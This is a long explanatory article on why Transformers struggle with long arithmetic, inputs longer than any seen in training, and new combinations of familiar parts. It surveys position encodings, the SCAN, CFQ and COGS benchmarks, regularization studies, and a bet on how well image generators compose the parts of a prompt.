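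By 2025, researchers had several ways to make small Transformers add and multiply. Bie and colleagues tested whether the best commercial models could add. They gave each model 100 random sums at every length from one to 100 digits, asked for just the answer, and accepted any reply that contained the correct number. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models all became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made some mistakes at 20 digits.

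Two kinds of mistake explained most of the failures. In a misalignment, the model added the numbers as if one of them had been shifted by a few places. In a close carry error, it carried from a column that added up to 9, or failed to carry from one that added up to 10. Together they accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. GPT-5 still split numbers into groups of three digits from the left, and it did noticeably better when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

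Bie and colleagues tested the compounding formula directly for close carries, using sums with exactly 15 borderline columns. They counted how many of these columns each model got through before its first carry error. The counts were often close to what independent errors would produce, especially for Google's small open model Gemma 3, but several models did better than predicted on the last borderline column.

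A small error rate per column compounds over a long sum. Two random digits add up to 9 or 10 in 19% of cases, so adding two 100-digit numbers involves about 19 of these borderline columns. If the model gets each one wrong 1% of the time, it gets the whole sum right with probability $0.99^{19}$, or about 83%. At an error rate of 0.1%, accuracy rises to about 98%, and it falls to 83% only when the numbers are about 1,000 digits long. Lowering the error rate may therefore delay failures to longer numbers without eliminating them.

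That is roughly what a later test shows. On October 31, 2026, Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave newer models 20 problems at each of several lengths, allowed them up to 32,768 tokens of reasoning and output, and set reasoning effort high. The study mentions no calculator or other tool. Some of the scores out of 20 were:

| Model | 100-digit sums | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums | 20-digit products |
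|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

At the lengths Bie and colleagues used, the three strongest models made no mistakes. At 1,000 digits, most of Gemini's failures came from running out of tokens, but the wrong answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude looked just like their right ones. The two tests differ too much to show whether the improvement came from better networks or from room to write out the working. Small models that must answer immediately still do poorly. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five of them nearly 17,000 multiplications, none larger than three digits by four, and they got between 25% and 61% right.

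### Unused repairs, and whether a calculator counts

Abacus embeddings were public in 2024, yet the leading models of 2025 still lost track of columns, so their developers had probably not adopted them. Developers had reason to hesitate, because McLeish and colleagues never tested their method on ordinary language and said that doing this would need a larger study. A company would also have to commit to a new position signal before an expensive training run to improve its model's long sums.

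Fixing a weakness after a model has been trained can also make the model worse at other tasks. Mohsenvand trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to do arithmetic one column at a time, while an ordinary program moved it from column to column. Because only 2,446 different situations can arise, Mohsenvand could check them all and prove that the model's steps are exact for numbers of any length. But an early version of this training cut the model's score on following instructions by 16.4 points. A later version that could also hold a conversation scored 5.8 points lower than the original model on school word problems.

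The damage may be avoidable, and the work is getting easier. *Don't Train It, Write It* (November 2026) described an AI agent that wrote addition directly into the weights of two small language models. The edited models were correct on every test sum of up to 30 digits, although the agent had only been able to run them on numbers of up to 12 digits. Bie and colleagues would still object that fixing weaknesses one by one as people discover them isn't a workable way to build a reliable general system.

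A model that can run Python hardly needs a special fix for arithmetic. In the tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code. It still made occasional mistakes, either because it didn't use the tool or because it miscopied the result.

For predicting when an AI system could total a company's accounts, sums done with a calculator count, and the gap had nearly closed by 2025. But they don't resolve the doubt that the failed sums raised about whether neural networks can follow a long procedure reliably, because an outside program follows the procedure, and many long procedures have no ready-made program. The October 2026 scores are better evidence on that question. They came seven years after Saxton and colleagues' tests and about two years after McLeish and colleagues showed that a small Transformer could do such arithmetic.

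## Length generalization: inputs longer than any seen in training

Long sums are hard for a Transformer partly because they are longer than the sums it trained on. Transformers have the same trouble on tasks without columns or carries. Length generalization means staying accurate on inputs longer than any in training. A common test of it is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. The answer for 0 1 1 0 1 is odd. A person can do this for a string of any length by reading from left to right, remembering only "odd" or "even" and switching at every 1.

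A Transformer can't take one step per bit within a single forward pass, because it has a fixed number of layers. But it can process all the bits at once, so it can count the ones and learn which counts are even. If every training string has between 10 and 20 ones, it only has to learn eleven answers, and none of them helps with 21 ones.

Anil, Wu and colleagues tested for this shortcut in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022). They kept every string at 30 bits and varied only the number of ones. After training on strings with 10 to 20 ones, the model was right 100% of the time within that range and no better than chance outside it. Since all the strings had the same length, unfamiliar positions can't explain the failure.

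Counting also gets harder as strings grow. Attention computes weighted averages, so an attention unit that weights every position equally outputs the fraction of ones, not their number. Changing a 0 to a 1 raises that fraction by 0.05 in a 20-bit string but by only 0.005 in a 200-bit string, and each such change has to flip the answer.

### Scale and written steps

Anil and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) Google's language model LaMDA in four sizes, from 244 million to 64 billion parameters. The parity strings had 10 to 21 bits in training and up to 40 in testing, and model size made little difference to accuracy on the longer strings. The same models also learned to work out the final value of a variable in short Python programs. They were nearly perfect on programs of three to eight lines, the lengths in training, but even the largest model quickly got worse on longer ones.

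Models fine-tuned to solve parity by writing out the running answer still failed on strings longer than those in training. For 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1, the running answer is 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0, where 1 means that the number of 1s so far is odd. Writing out these steps should have solved the problem, because each step requires at most one switch between odd and even. But even the early steps went wrong when the whole string was too long, which suggests that attention was picking out the wrong bits.

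Putting a few short worked examples in the prompt, without changing the model, did work. Anil and colleagues turned parity into a story about people who either flip a coin or don't, and had a 128-billion-parameter LaMDA write which side was up after each person. In one instance, it produced a correct 20-step solution from examples with three people. Larger models did better with this method. Adding fine-tuning on such prompts further improved performance on parity but did little for the Python programs.

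The first method that clearly worked on inputs longer than those in training was a workaround. Most later research focused instead on changing a component, usually the position encoding.

### Repairing the position signal

GPT-3 and many other early models learn their position vectors during training. If no training text is longer than 16 tokens, the vector for position 17 never enters a calculation, so training never adjusts it. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) proved that such a vector carries no information about the task. They also trained one-layer networks on texts of 8 to 16 tokens to copy the second-to-last token. With learned position vectors, accuracy was 100% at the trained lengths and about 7% on longer texts, where guessing would give 5%.

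The same network with rotary encoding, which most large language models now use, still scored 83% at 48 tokens. Rotary encoding turns each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so that comparing the two depends only on the distance between the tokens, as with the relative positions that helped with addition. Accuracy still falls as texts get longer, because more tokens compete for attention. If a wrong token gets on average $\bar r$ times the weight of the right one, then in a text of $L$ tokens the right one gets

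$$a(L) = \frac{1}{1 + (L-1)\,\bar r}$$

With $\bar r = 0.01$, that is 87% of the attention at 16 tokens, 68% at 48 and only 9% at 1,000.

*ALiBi*, which Press, Smith and Lewis published in 2022, also works with distances. It adds no position vectors and instead subtracts a penalty from the attention score that grows with the distance between the two tokens:

$$\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} - m\,(t-j)$$

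With $m = 0.5$, a token ten places back loses 5 points, which cuts its weight relative to the current token to about 1/150 of what it would otherwise be. The penalty is defined for any distance. It suits ordinary prose, where recent words usually matter most, but not a task that depends on one particular earlier token. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, a network using ALiBi scored about 97% at copying the token one place back, but only 11% to 13% at copying the token two places back.

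*No encoding at all* works surprisingly well. Each token in a language model can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, which is enough to reveal the order. Suppose the first layer averages evenly over the tokens available at each position, and the marker at the start of the text contributes a 1 while every other token contributes a 0. The result is 1/5 at the fifth token and 1/50 at the fiftieth. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that the first layer can recover positions without any encoding. They also trained networks of about 107 million parameters on ten tasks, including copying, sorting, addition and parity, mostly with examples of up to 20 items in training and up to 40 in testing. Networks with no encoding ranked first overall. The encoding from Google's T5 model, which learns a separate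 adjustment for each distance and uses one shared value for all very long distances, ranked second. ALiBi came in the middle, while rotary encoding and the original Transformer's encoding did poorly.

However, the best-ranked method may still work poorly. LaMDA, the model that failed on parity, used the T5 encoding. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) describes a 1.1-billion-parameter language model trained without position encoding on texts of 2,048 tokens. Leaving out the encoding reduced the rise in prediction error on longer texts but did not eliminate it.

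*Randomized positions*, which Ruoss and colleagues proposed in 2023, address the problem of untrained positions by numbering the tokens of a training text with random integers from a much larger range, in ascending order. A ten-token text might have the positions 3, 18, 40 and so on to 190, so the network trains on large position numbers without needing long texts. Abacus embeddings similarly start counting digits at a random number. But someone has to choose the largest number in advance, and a long enough input will still exceed it.

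Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, removed that limit by using fractions. During training, each token gets a random number between 0 and 1, again in ascending order. In use, the positions are evenly spaced over the same range:

$$p_i = \frac{2i-1}{2\max(n_{\text{train}},\, n_{\text{input}})}$$

The network then multiplies the positions by 1,000. If a network trained on four tokens receives eight, their positions are 62.5, 187.5 and so on up to 937.5, all within the familiar range. The spacing is tighter, but the network has already seen many spacings in its randomized training. On a copying task, this method kept accuracy at roughly 80% on inputs twice as long as those in training, while a network without position encoding fell to around 20% at one and a half times the length. The gains were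 clearest on copying, reversing and sorting. The models Shimizu and colleagues used had about 100 million parameters, and their accuracy still declined as inputs got longer.

### The luck of the training run

Some of the best results depend on chance. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained a 25-million-parameter Transformer on sums of up to 40 digits and got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. They needed to combine four aids. They reversed the numbers, randomized the positions, and marked matching digits with the same letter, so that 42 + 39 became a4b2 + a3b9. The fourth aid was FIRE, an encoding that uses a small learned function to adjust the attention score between two tokens, based on the distance between them relative to how far into the text the later one is.

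The 98% was the best of ten runs. All ten used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Every run had almost no error on the training data and was perfect on sums of up to 40 digits, but accuracy on longer sums varied widely. In a second test with three sets of starting weights and five data orders, the order of the data also affected accuracy, although some starting weights did well with almost any order.

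A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that a network can't learn a task, and a published success may be the best of many attempts. Accuracy at the trained lengths doesn't show whether a run will generalize to longer inputs. Two years earlier, Anil and colleagues had found that models with about the same error on strings of familiar lengths performed very differently on longer ones, depending on settings such as the learning rate.

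The aids also interact. Randomized positions greatly improved FIRE but made another relative encoding much worse. Networks with no position encoding did best in the comparison by Kazemnejad and colleagues, but here they lost accuracy beyond 60 digits, while the best FIRE run did not.

### A language for what Transformers learn

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed a rule for predicting which tasks a Transformer can extend to longer inputs. The rule is based on RASP, a programming language from 2021 whose programs translate into Transformer weights. A RASP program is a fixed list of steps with no loops. Each step either changes every token separately or, like attention, collects values for each token from earlier tokens that meet some condition. Their version, RASP-L, leaves out operations that a network could perform in principle but would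 have trouble learning. In particular, a program may compare two positions or move to the next one, but may not do other arithmetic with positions.

Their conjecture is that a Transformer will probably generalize to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

1. A single network can do the task at every length.
2. A short RASP-L program describes how.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter, wrong program fits them too.

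Copying illustrates the conjecture. To copy "c a d b", a network can find the token it has just written in the original and write the one that follows. After "a" it writes "d", however long the list is. This rule fails on "a b a a", because "a" is followed by "b" in one place and by "a" in another. The network then has to track its position in the list, which takes arithmetic with positions. The conjecture therefore predicts that networks will copy longer lists correctly when all the tokens differ and fail when tokens repeat. Networks trained on lists of up to 40 different tokens did copy lists of 50 perfectly, and networks trained on repeating tokens failed on longer lists. Counting, sorting and finding the most common item also have short programs, and networks generalized on these tasks too. Parity and ordinary addition don't have short programs, and networks did no better than chance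 on inputs five or more tokens longer than those in training.

These results could reflect a rule fitted to known cases, so the more convincing evidence comes from changing the tasks. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues designed a format for parity in which letters label the bits and the network writes down the label of each 1 and the running answer. This version has a short program, and most runs trained on strings of more than 35 bits solved 50-bit strings perfectly. The researchers also tested written steps for finding the most common item. These steps look natural to a person but need a longer program, and they made the network perform worse, as the conjecture predicted. The conjecture may also explain why Anil and colleagues got disappointing results from written steps, since their basic format had no labels to help the network find its place.

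The rule applies only to tasks with exact procedures, and it doesn't predict how far beyond the training length a network will generalize. Someone also has to find the program, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues don't claim that the trained weights resemble the program.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. Their idealized learner sees the right answers for all inputs up to length $n/2$ and chooses nearly the simplest Transformer that fits them. Their measure of simplicity includes the number of layers, the size of the weights, and how strongly position alone draws attention to distant tokens. If a single fixed rule using only local and repeating position information solves the task at all lengths, then for large enough $n$ the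 chosen Transformer is right on inputs up to length $n$. The theorem doesn't establish how large $n$ must be, and real training doesn't search for the simplest network in this way.

To work out which tasks qualify, they extended C-RASP, a simpler language built around counting how many earlier tokens meet a condition. A C-RASP program can check whether a string has more ones than zeros by counting both and comparing, but it can't compute parity.

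### The 2026 tests

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories, including C-RASP, with what small Transformers learned. The networks trained on inputs of up to 32 items. To give each task the best chance, the researchers tried nine position encodings in three sizes of network, with five random seeds each. They counted a task as solved if any one network reached 90%, after a correction for guessing, at every tested input size up to 256.

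C-RASP correctly predicted the results on 13 of the 16 tasks, more than any other theory. Only six tasks were solvable, however, so predicting failure every time would have been correct for ten. C-RASP wrongly predicted success on two bracket-matching tasks with limited nesting, one with a single type of bracket and one with two. It also wrongly predicted failure at finding an earlier copy of a token and reading what follows it. C-RASP can count but can't look something up by its content, while real attention can do both.

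Most of the theories leave out the reason that networks failed at parity. Even on eight-bit strings, networks trained on 65,536 examples got only 50% to 59% of those examples right, so they had learned almost nothing, rather than a shortcut that broke down on longer strings. Theories that Transformers can't express parity therefore made the right prediction, but perhaps for the wrong reason. The likelier explanation comes from a theory about training, in which tasks are hard to learn when changing almost any single bit changes the answer.

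Being able to represent a solution is thus not enough, and Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, asked how common the solutions are. For one-layer networks, they calculated what share of all possible weight settings, within fixed bounds, solves a task perfectly at length $n$:

| Task | Share of settings that solve it | Accuracy at ten times the training length |
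|---|---|---|
| Report the first bit | constant | 100% |
| Decide whether ones outnumber zeros | proportional to $1/(n \log n)$ | 83% |
| Report the bit at a given position | proportional to $1/n^3$ | 60% |

For the last task, the share shrinks a thousandfold between 50 and 500 tokens, and 60% accuracy is not far above guessing. The calculation also showed which errors grow with length. Zhu and Chiang changed the network so that one of these errors no longer grew. As a result, the share fell only as $1/n$, and accuracy rose to 85%. The ranking has an exception even in their own tests, and it's unclear whether the approach extends to networks with many layers.

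Unseen positions don't fully explain the failures either. *Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) kept the context at 256 tokens and trained networks to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens. Accuracy fell at delays outside that range, even though all the positions were familiar from training. Networks without position encoding performed best and those with rotary encoding worst.

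### Encoding or regularization

Length generalization also depends on regularization, meaning methods that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, found that longer training can make a Transformer worse on long inputs even while it still works well at the trained length. Weight decay, a standard method that pulls the weights toward zero, made this decline faster. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's internal values during training, reduced the decline, but only when applied after the step that normalizes those values. Common software applies it before that step.

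They tested this on SmolLM3, an open model with three billion parameters, at a stage when it had trained on texts of 4,000 tokens. In the layers that use rotary encoding, they let each token attend only to the latest 4,000 tokens, which is called sliding-window attention. They left the layers without position encoding as they were, and then trained the model a little further. The table shows scores out of 100 on finding one fact planted in a long text and on RULER, a broader set of long-text tasks:

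| Version | Planted fact, 8,000 tokens | Planted fact, 256,000 tokens | RULER, 4,000 tokens | RULER, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 0 |
| Sliding window only | 0 | 0 | 83.4 | 0 |
| With weight decay | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 0 |
| With dropout in the usual place | 82.2 | 0 | 76.1 | 0.9 |
| With dropout moved | 100 | 100 | 74.1 | 25.5 |

The sliding window by itself didn't help here, and the improvement came from moving the dropout. The experiment doesn't show that regularization matters more in general, because every version with dropout also had the sliding window. The score at the trained length also fell by nine points, and the perfect score for finding a planted fact makes the repair look more complete than it is, as the RULER score at 32,000 tokens shows. But the result casts doubt on earlier comparisons of position encodings, which may partly have measured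 how well each encoding worked with a particular way of training. For example, Zhou, Alon and colleagues left out dropout because it had badly hurt their results on long sums, which Vasylenko and colleagues attribute to where the dropout was placed.

### No repair for every task

Nobody has found a change to the network that works on all these tasks. Altabaa and colleagues found that looking up an item by its number generalized with the original Transformer's positional encoding, while finding an earlier copy of a token generalized with relative encodings. Matching one type of bracket with unlimited nesting generalized only without positional encoding, and only for a single seed in one of 27 set-ups. For ten of the 16 tasks, no combination they tried generalized.

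Written steps come closest to a general solution. In theory, a Transformer that can write enough intermediate tokens can carry out any computation. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, a 2022 study of tasks like parity and bracket matching, found that randomly shifting the positions helped but left errors, while combining written steps with a preference for recent tokens solved the problem. When Altabaa and colleagues let GPT-5 reason before answering, it solved most of their tasks at up to 128 items, including parity. Without reasoning, none of the five commercial and open models they tested could do parity at that size. The coin-flip prompts of July 2022 were a better guide to what products would do than any of the new encodings.

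As Vasylenko and colleagues describe, developers also avoid the problem by training a model first on short texts and then on longer ones, so that fewer inputs exceed the training length. This works up to the length a company is willing to pay to train on, but the model may still fail on longer inputs.

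## Compositionality: known parts in new combinations

Developers can train on longer texts until few inputs exceed the training length, but they can't train on every combination of words or objects. A thousand nouns and a thousand adjectives make a million pairs, and most sentences combine far more than two words. People understand new combinations by reusing what they know about the parts. Someone who has just learned the verb "dax" immediately understands "dax twice". Researchers call this compositional generalization, which means handling new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. They have argued since the 1980s about whether neural networks can do it.

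In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks can't combine known parts in new ways, at least not in the way people do. As Kim and Linzen (2020) explain in *COGS*, the argument starts from pairs of sentences such as "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Anyone who understands one understands the other, a link Fodor and Pylyshyn called systematicity. They explained it by a mechanism that uses rules to build a sentence's meaning from its parts, so both sentences need the same words and rules. A network that only learns associations has no such mechanism and could in principle learn one without the other.

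This shows at most that nothing in a network's design guarantees systematicity. Training might still produce it, provided that vectors can hold the structure of a sentence at all. Simply adding up the vectors of the words won't do, because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" then come out the same. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a way around this. Each word has a vector $f$ and each grammatical role has a vector $r$. The network multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector, and then adds up the results for the whole sentence:

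$$E = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

Suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 0), and the object role is (0, 1). If we leave out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes a grid with (1, 2) in the subject column and (3, 1) in the object column. For "dogs chase cats", the two pairs switch columns.

Smolensky meant this as a design for networks, but ordinary training seems to produce something similar. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) fitted an equation of this kind to the internal vectors of seven language models. When they replaced a network's vectors with the equation's output, its behavior barely changed. They could also move "clever" from the subject to the object in the network's internal representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the network then behaved as if its input had been "the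 doctor helped the clever lawyer".

That evidence came 38 years after the original argument. In the meantime, researchers mostly studied the networks' behavior. In a 1994 review, Robert Hadley found that none of the networks built by then were as systematic as people, and later experiments had mixed results.

### Four tests

From 2017 on, researchers built large artificial datasets in which the test items combine familiar parts in unfamiliar ways. These are simplified items from four of them:

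| Test | Input | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN | jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |
| CFQ | Was M0 a screenwriter | `select count(*) where {M0 a ns:film.writer}` |
| COGS | A cat smiled | cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁) |
| PCFG | reverse copy C12 J14 W3 | W3 J14 C12 |

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands made from 13 words. Recurrent networks trained on a random 80% of the commands got 99.8% of the rest right. Lake and Baroni then trained networks on data in which "jump" appeared only on its own, while "walk", "run" and "look" appeared in every kind of combination. The best network got 1.2% of commands such as "jump twice" right.

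The networks did much better in the same experiment with "turn left", getting 90.3% right. This is probably because the action LTURN also appears in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had seen it combined with other actions. Their mistakes were still strange. For example, one network could do "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

Accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands rose as training included more examples of the new word in use, from 38.3% with eight different combinations to 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. So the networks could generalize, but they needed far more examples than a person would.

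SCAN also has a length test, in which the answers are longer than any in training. The best network scored 20.8% on it. The test is partly one of composition. According to *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020), about 80% of the test's items use a pattern like "jump around left thrice". That pattern takes 24 actions, so it never occurs in the training set, where the limit is 22.

Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, wanted a more realistic test and a way to measure how new the combinations are. Their dataset, CFQ, has about 239,000 English questions, many of them about films, and the network must turn each into a database query. A network might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and then face "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". If combination $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the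 training set and $q_k$ of the test set, the difference between the two sets is

$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

$D$ is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the sets have no combination in common. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it depends mainly on whether a combination occurs in training at all, not on how often. Keysers and colleagues searched for splits that made $D$ as large as possible, about 0.7, while keeping the individual parts almost equally common in both sets. A Transformer scored 98.5% on a random split and 17.9% on these splits. Its most common mistake was to leave out part of the question, such as "female" in "female Spanish film producer".

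Kim and Linzen's COGS tests whether a network can translate a sentence into a logical formula for its meaning. In the example above, x₁ is a cat and x₂ is an act of smiling that x₁ performs. The training set contains "hedgehog" only as a subject, but the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog", where it is an object. COGS tests 21 such gaps. Transformers and LSTMs scored 96% to 99% on ordinary test sentences but only 16% to 35% on the new combinations. They had the most trouble when the structure itself was new, for example when phrases like "the cake on the table" were subjects in the test but only objects in training. Kim and Linzen concluded that higher scores would require networks with more built-in structure than Transformers or LSTMs have.

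### Better settings for the same network

Seven months after COGS came out, three researchers in Switzerland submitted a paper with much higher scores from ordinary Transformers. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, suspected that earlier researchers had copied settings from machine translation without checking whether they suited these tests. The table compares the earlier scores, in percent, with their best ones:

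| Test | Earlier Transformer | Best new version |
|---|---|---|
| COGS | 35 | 81 |
| PCFG, longer sequences | 50 | 85 |
| PCFG, new combinations | 72 | 96 |
| SCAN, training answers up to 26 actions | 0 | 100 |
| SCAN, training answers up to 22 actions | 0 | 20 |
| CFQ, average of the hard splits | 19 | 20 |

On COGS, the largest single improvement came from training for longer. Kim and Linzen had used early stopping, a common practice. They tested the network every 500 training steps on sentences of the same kind as the training data, and stopped training after five tests in a row without improvement. When Csordás and colleagues turned off early stopping in the original code and changed nothing else, the COGS score rose from 35% to 65%. On PCFG, a set of list-editing tasks from *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), going through the training data about 237 times instead of 25 raised the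 score on longer sequences from 50% to 65%.

Another setting that mattered a lot was the relative size of the word and position vectors, which the network adds together. If the position vectors are too large, they drown out the words. The original Transformer multiplies the word vectors by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. Csordás and colleagues instead divided the position vectors by $\sqrt{d}$ and changed the word vectors' starting values. With their other settings in place, this scored 80% on COGS, only slightly above the original method's 78%, while no scaling scored 62%. On the longer PCFG sequences, their method scored 65%, the original 47% and no scaling 63%.

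Relative positions and shared layers helped more on PCFG. In a standard Transformer every layer has its own weights, so a layer may learn only the operations that came up at its stage during training. If "reverse" always came first, a later layer may never learn to reverse a list. A Universal Transformer uses the same weights in every layer, so an operation it learns at one stage is available at all of them. On the longer sequences, shared layers raised the score from 65% to 78%, and adding relative positions raised it to 85%. On COGS, relative positions added only about a point, and shared layers made the results slightly worse.

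Nobody had noticed this because researchers normally choose settings by testing on validation data, which they set aside from the same source as the training data. On COGS, every version scored about 100% on this data, although accuracy on new combinations ranged from 62% to 80%. The validation score therefore couldn't show which settings were better, and early stopping ended training when the network had mastered the familiar sentences but was still improving on the others. Even validation data with new combinations might have misled anyone who tracked the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) instead of accuracy. On COGS and CFQ, the loss on new combinations rose even as accuracy improved, because the network became more confident in its remaining mistakes.

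Csordás and colleagues had no validation set for new combinations and had to look at the test set, so their scores may be slightly too high. But the earlier scores were also an unreliable measure of what Transformers can do. Changing the random seed in the original COGS code from 1 to 2 lowered the score to 2.5%.

The output format of COGS may explain part of what remained. *ReCOGS* (2023) reports that three incidental details of how COGS writes its formulas greatly affect the results. For example, COGS numbers its variables by each word's position in the sentence, and the network must reproduce the numbers exactly, although any consistent numbering would have the same meaning. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) raised a similar objection to SCAN early on, arguing that doing well on it doesn't necessarily require strong generalization.

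Bad settings don't explain the poor results on CFQ, where the same methods gained about one point. *Compositional Generalization in Dependency Parsing* (2021) mentions an enlarged version of CFQ that stayed difficult for Transformers even with much more training data.

### New designs, new data and new prompts

Other researchers tried to build composition into the network. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) introduced a design that handles word order and word meaning separately, and it did much better than other recurrent networks on "jump". Some later systems with symbolic components reached 100% on SCAN, but Csordás and colleagues point out that methods designed for SCAN brought only limited gains on other datasets. Replacing one known verb with another is enough to solve much of SCAN but little of COGS. *Compositional Generalization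 Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) makes the same distinction within COGS, between putting a new word into a fixed template and understanding a sentence structure that never occurred in training.

Changing the training data can be enough to get a network to use new words in new combinations. In *From SCAN to Real Data*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2020) invented variants of the SCAN verbs, such as "jump_0", which means the same as "jump". With a single training example for each variant, an ordinary recurrent network got 99.92% of the new combinations right. However, this problem is easier than Lake and Baroni's, because the network had already seen the action JUMP in many combinations and only had to learn another name for it.

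Meta-learning changes the training more deeply, by having the network train on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. In a 2019 version by Brenden Lake, the meanings of words changed from task to task, so the network couldn't rely on memorizing them and had to work out each one from a few examples. In 2023 SCAN's creators published a more ambitious version, called meta-learning for compositionality, which trained on a long series of made-up grammars but still failed SCAN's length test.

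One objection to this approach is that the researchers may be building the systematicity into the training tasks. Han and Padó (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Relationship between In-context Learning and Compositional Generalization*, note that the 2019 version used SCAN's true grammar to decide which words to swap, and nobody has such a grammar for ordinary language. Their own method needs no grammar. They string the training examples together in random orders and train a Transformer to answer each one using those before it. For SCAN, they also shuffle the action labels. This improved results on COGS and on hard SCAN splits, although the network can only learn the kinds of generalization that its dataset contains.

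*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) introduced *least-to-most prompting*, which nearly solved SCAN without changing the network. A large language model splits a command into easier ones and solves them in order. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example "look around right thrice and walk twice". The model first breaks this down into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It then translates "look right", adds the answer to the prompt, uses that to translate "look around right", and so on, so that each step adds only a little to what the model has already worked out.

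*A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports that a model reached 99.7% accuracy on SCAN when given eight examples of how to split commands and 14 of how to translate them. Plain chain of thought reached 16%. The result also depended on the model, since two others scored 76% and 61% with the same method. The method was a workaround, because people had to write the examples of how to split commands, which is feasible for a grammar as small as SCAN's, and an ordinary program expanded the model's shorthand into the full list of actions. The method came four and a half years after SCAN.

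### The bet on composed pictures

Image generators had the same weakness, and anyone could see it in their pictures. In 2022 OpenAI's DALL·E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when asked for an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. The blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most such errors, perhaps within months. Vitor, a reader, replied that the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI.

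In June 2022 they bet $100 on it. As Alexander recounts in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, they agreed on five prompts: the fox, a raven with a key in its mouth, a llama with a bell on its tail, a cat in a top hat, and a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball. Alexander would win if, by June 1, 2025, a model given ten tries at each prompt produced at least one picture that was right in every detail for three of the five. The writer Gwern would settle disputes.

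Only three months later, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander declared victory with pictures from Google's Imagen. Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI output, then asked ten of its raters to check. Most accepted the cat, but they split evenly on the llama, because the bell looked like a globe, and none of them thought the farmer looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew the claim. The scores rose slowly after that:

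| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL·E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL·E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander and Gwern |

Forecasters expected an image model to win the bet sooner. The community forecast in Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) was 90%, but no model won that year. Judgments also varied, and a post titled *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* gave Imagen 3 four out of five, one more than Alexander did.

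The winning pictures came from an image generator that OpenAI had released on March 25, 2025, 33 months after the bet began. Its predecessor, DALL·E, is a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into a picture that fits a text. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the new generator as embedded in the GPT-4o language model. OpenAI says it is autoregressive, meaning that it produces a picture piece by piece, as a language model produces text. OpenAI hasn't published the details, but the newsletter Interconnects guessed that a diffusion model still finishes the picture.

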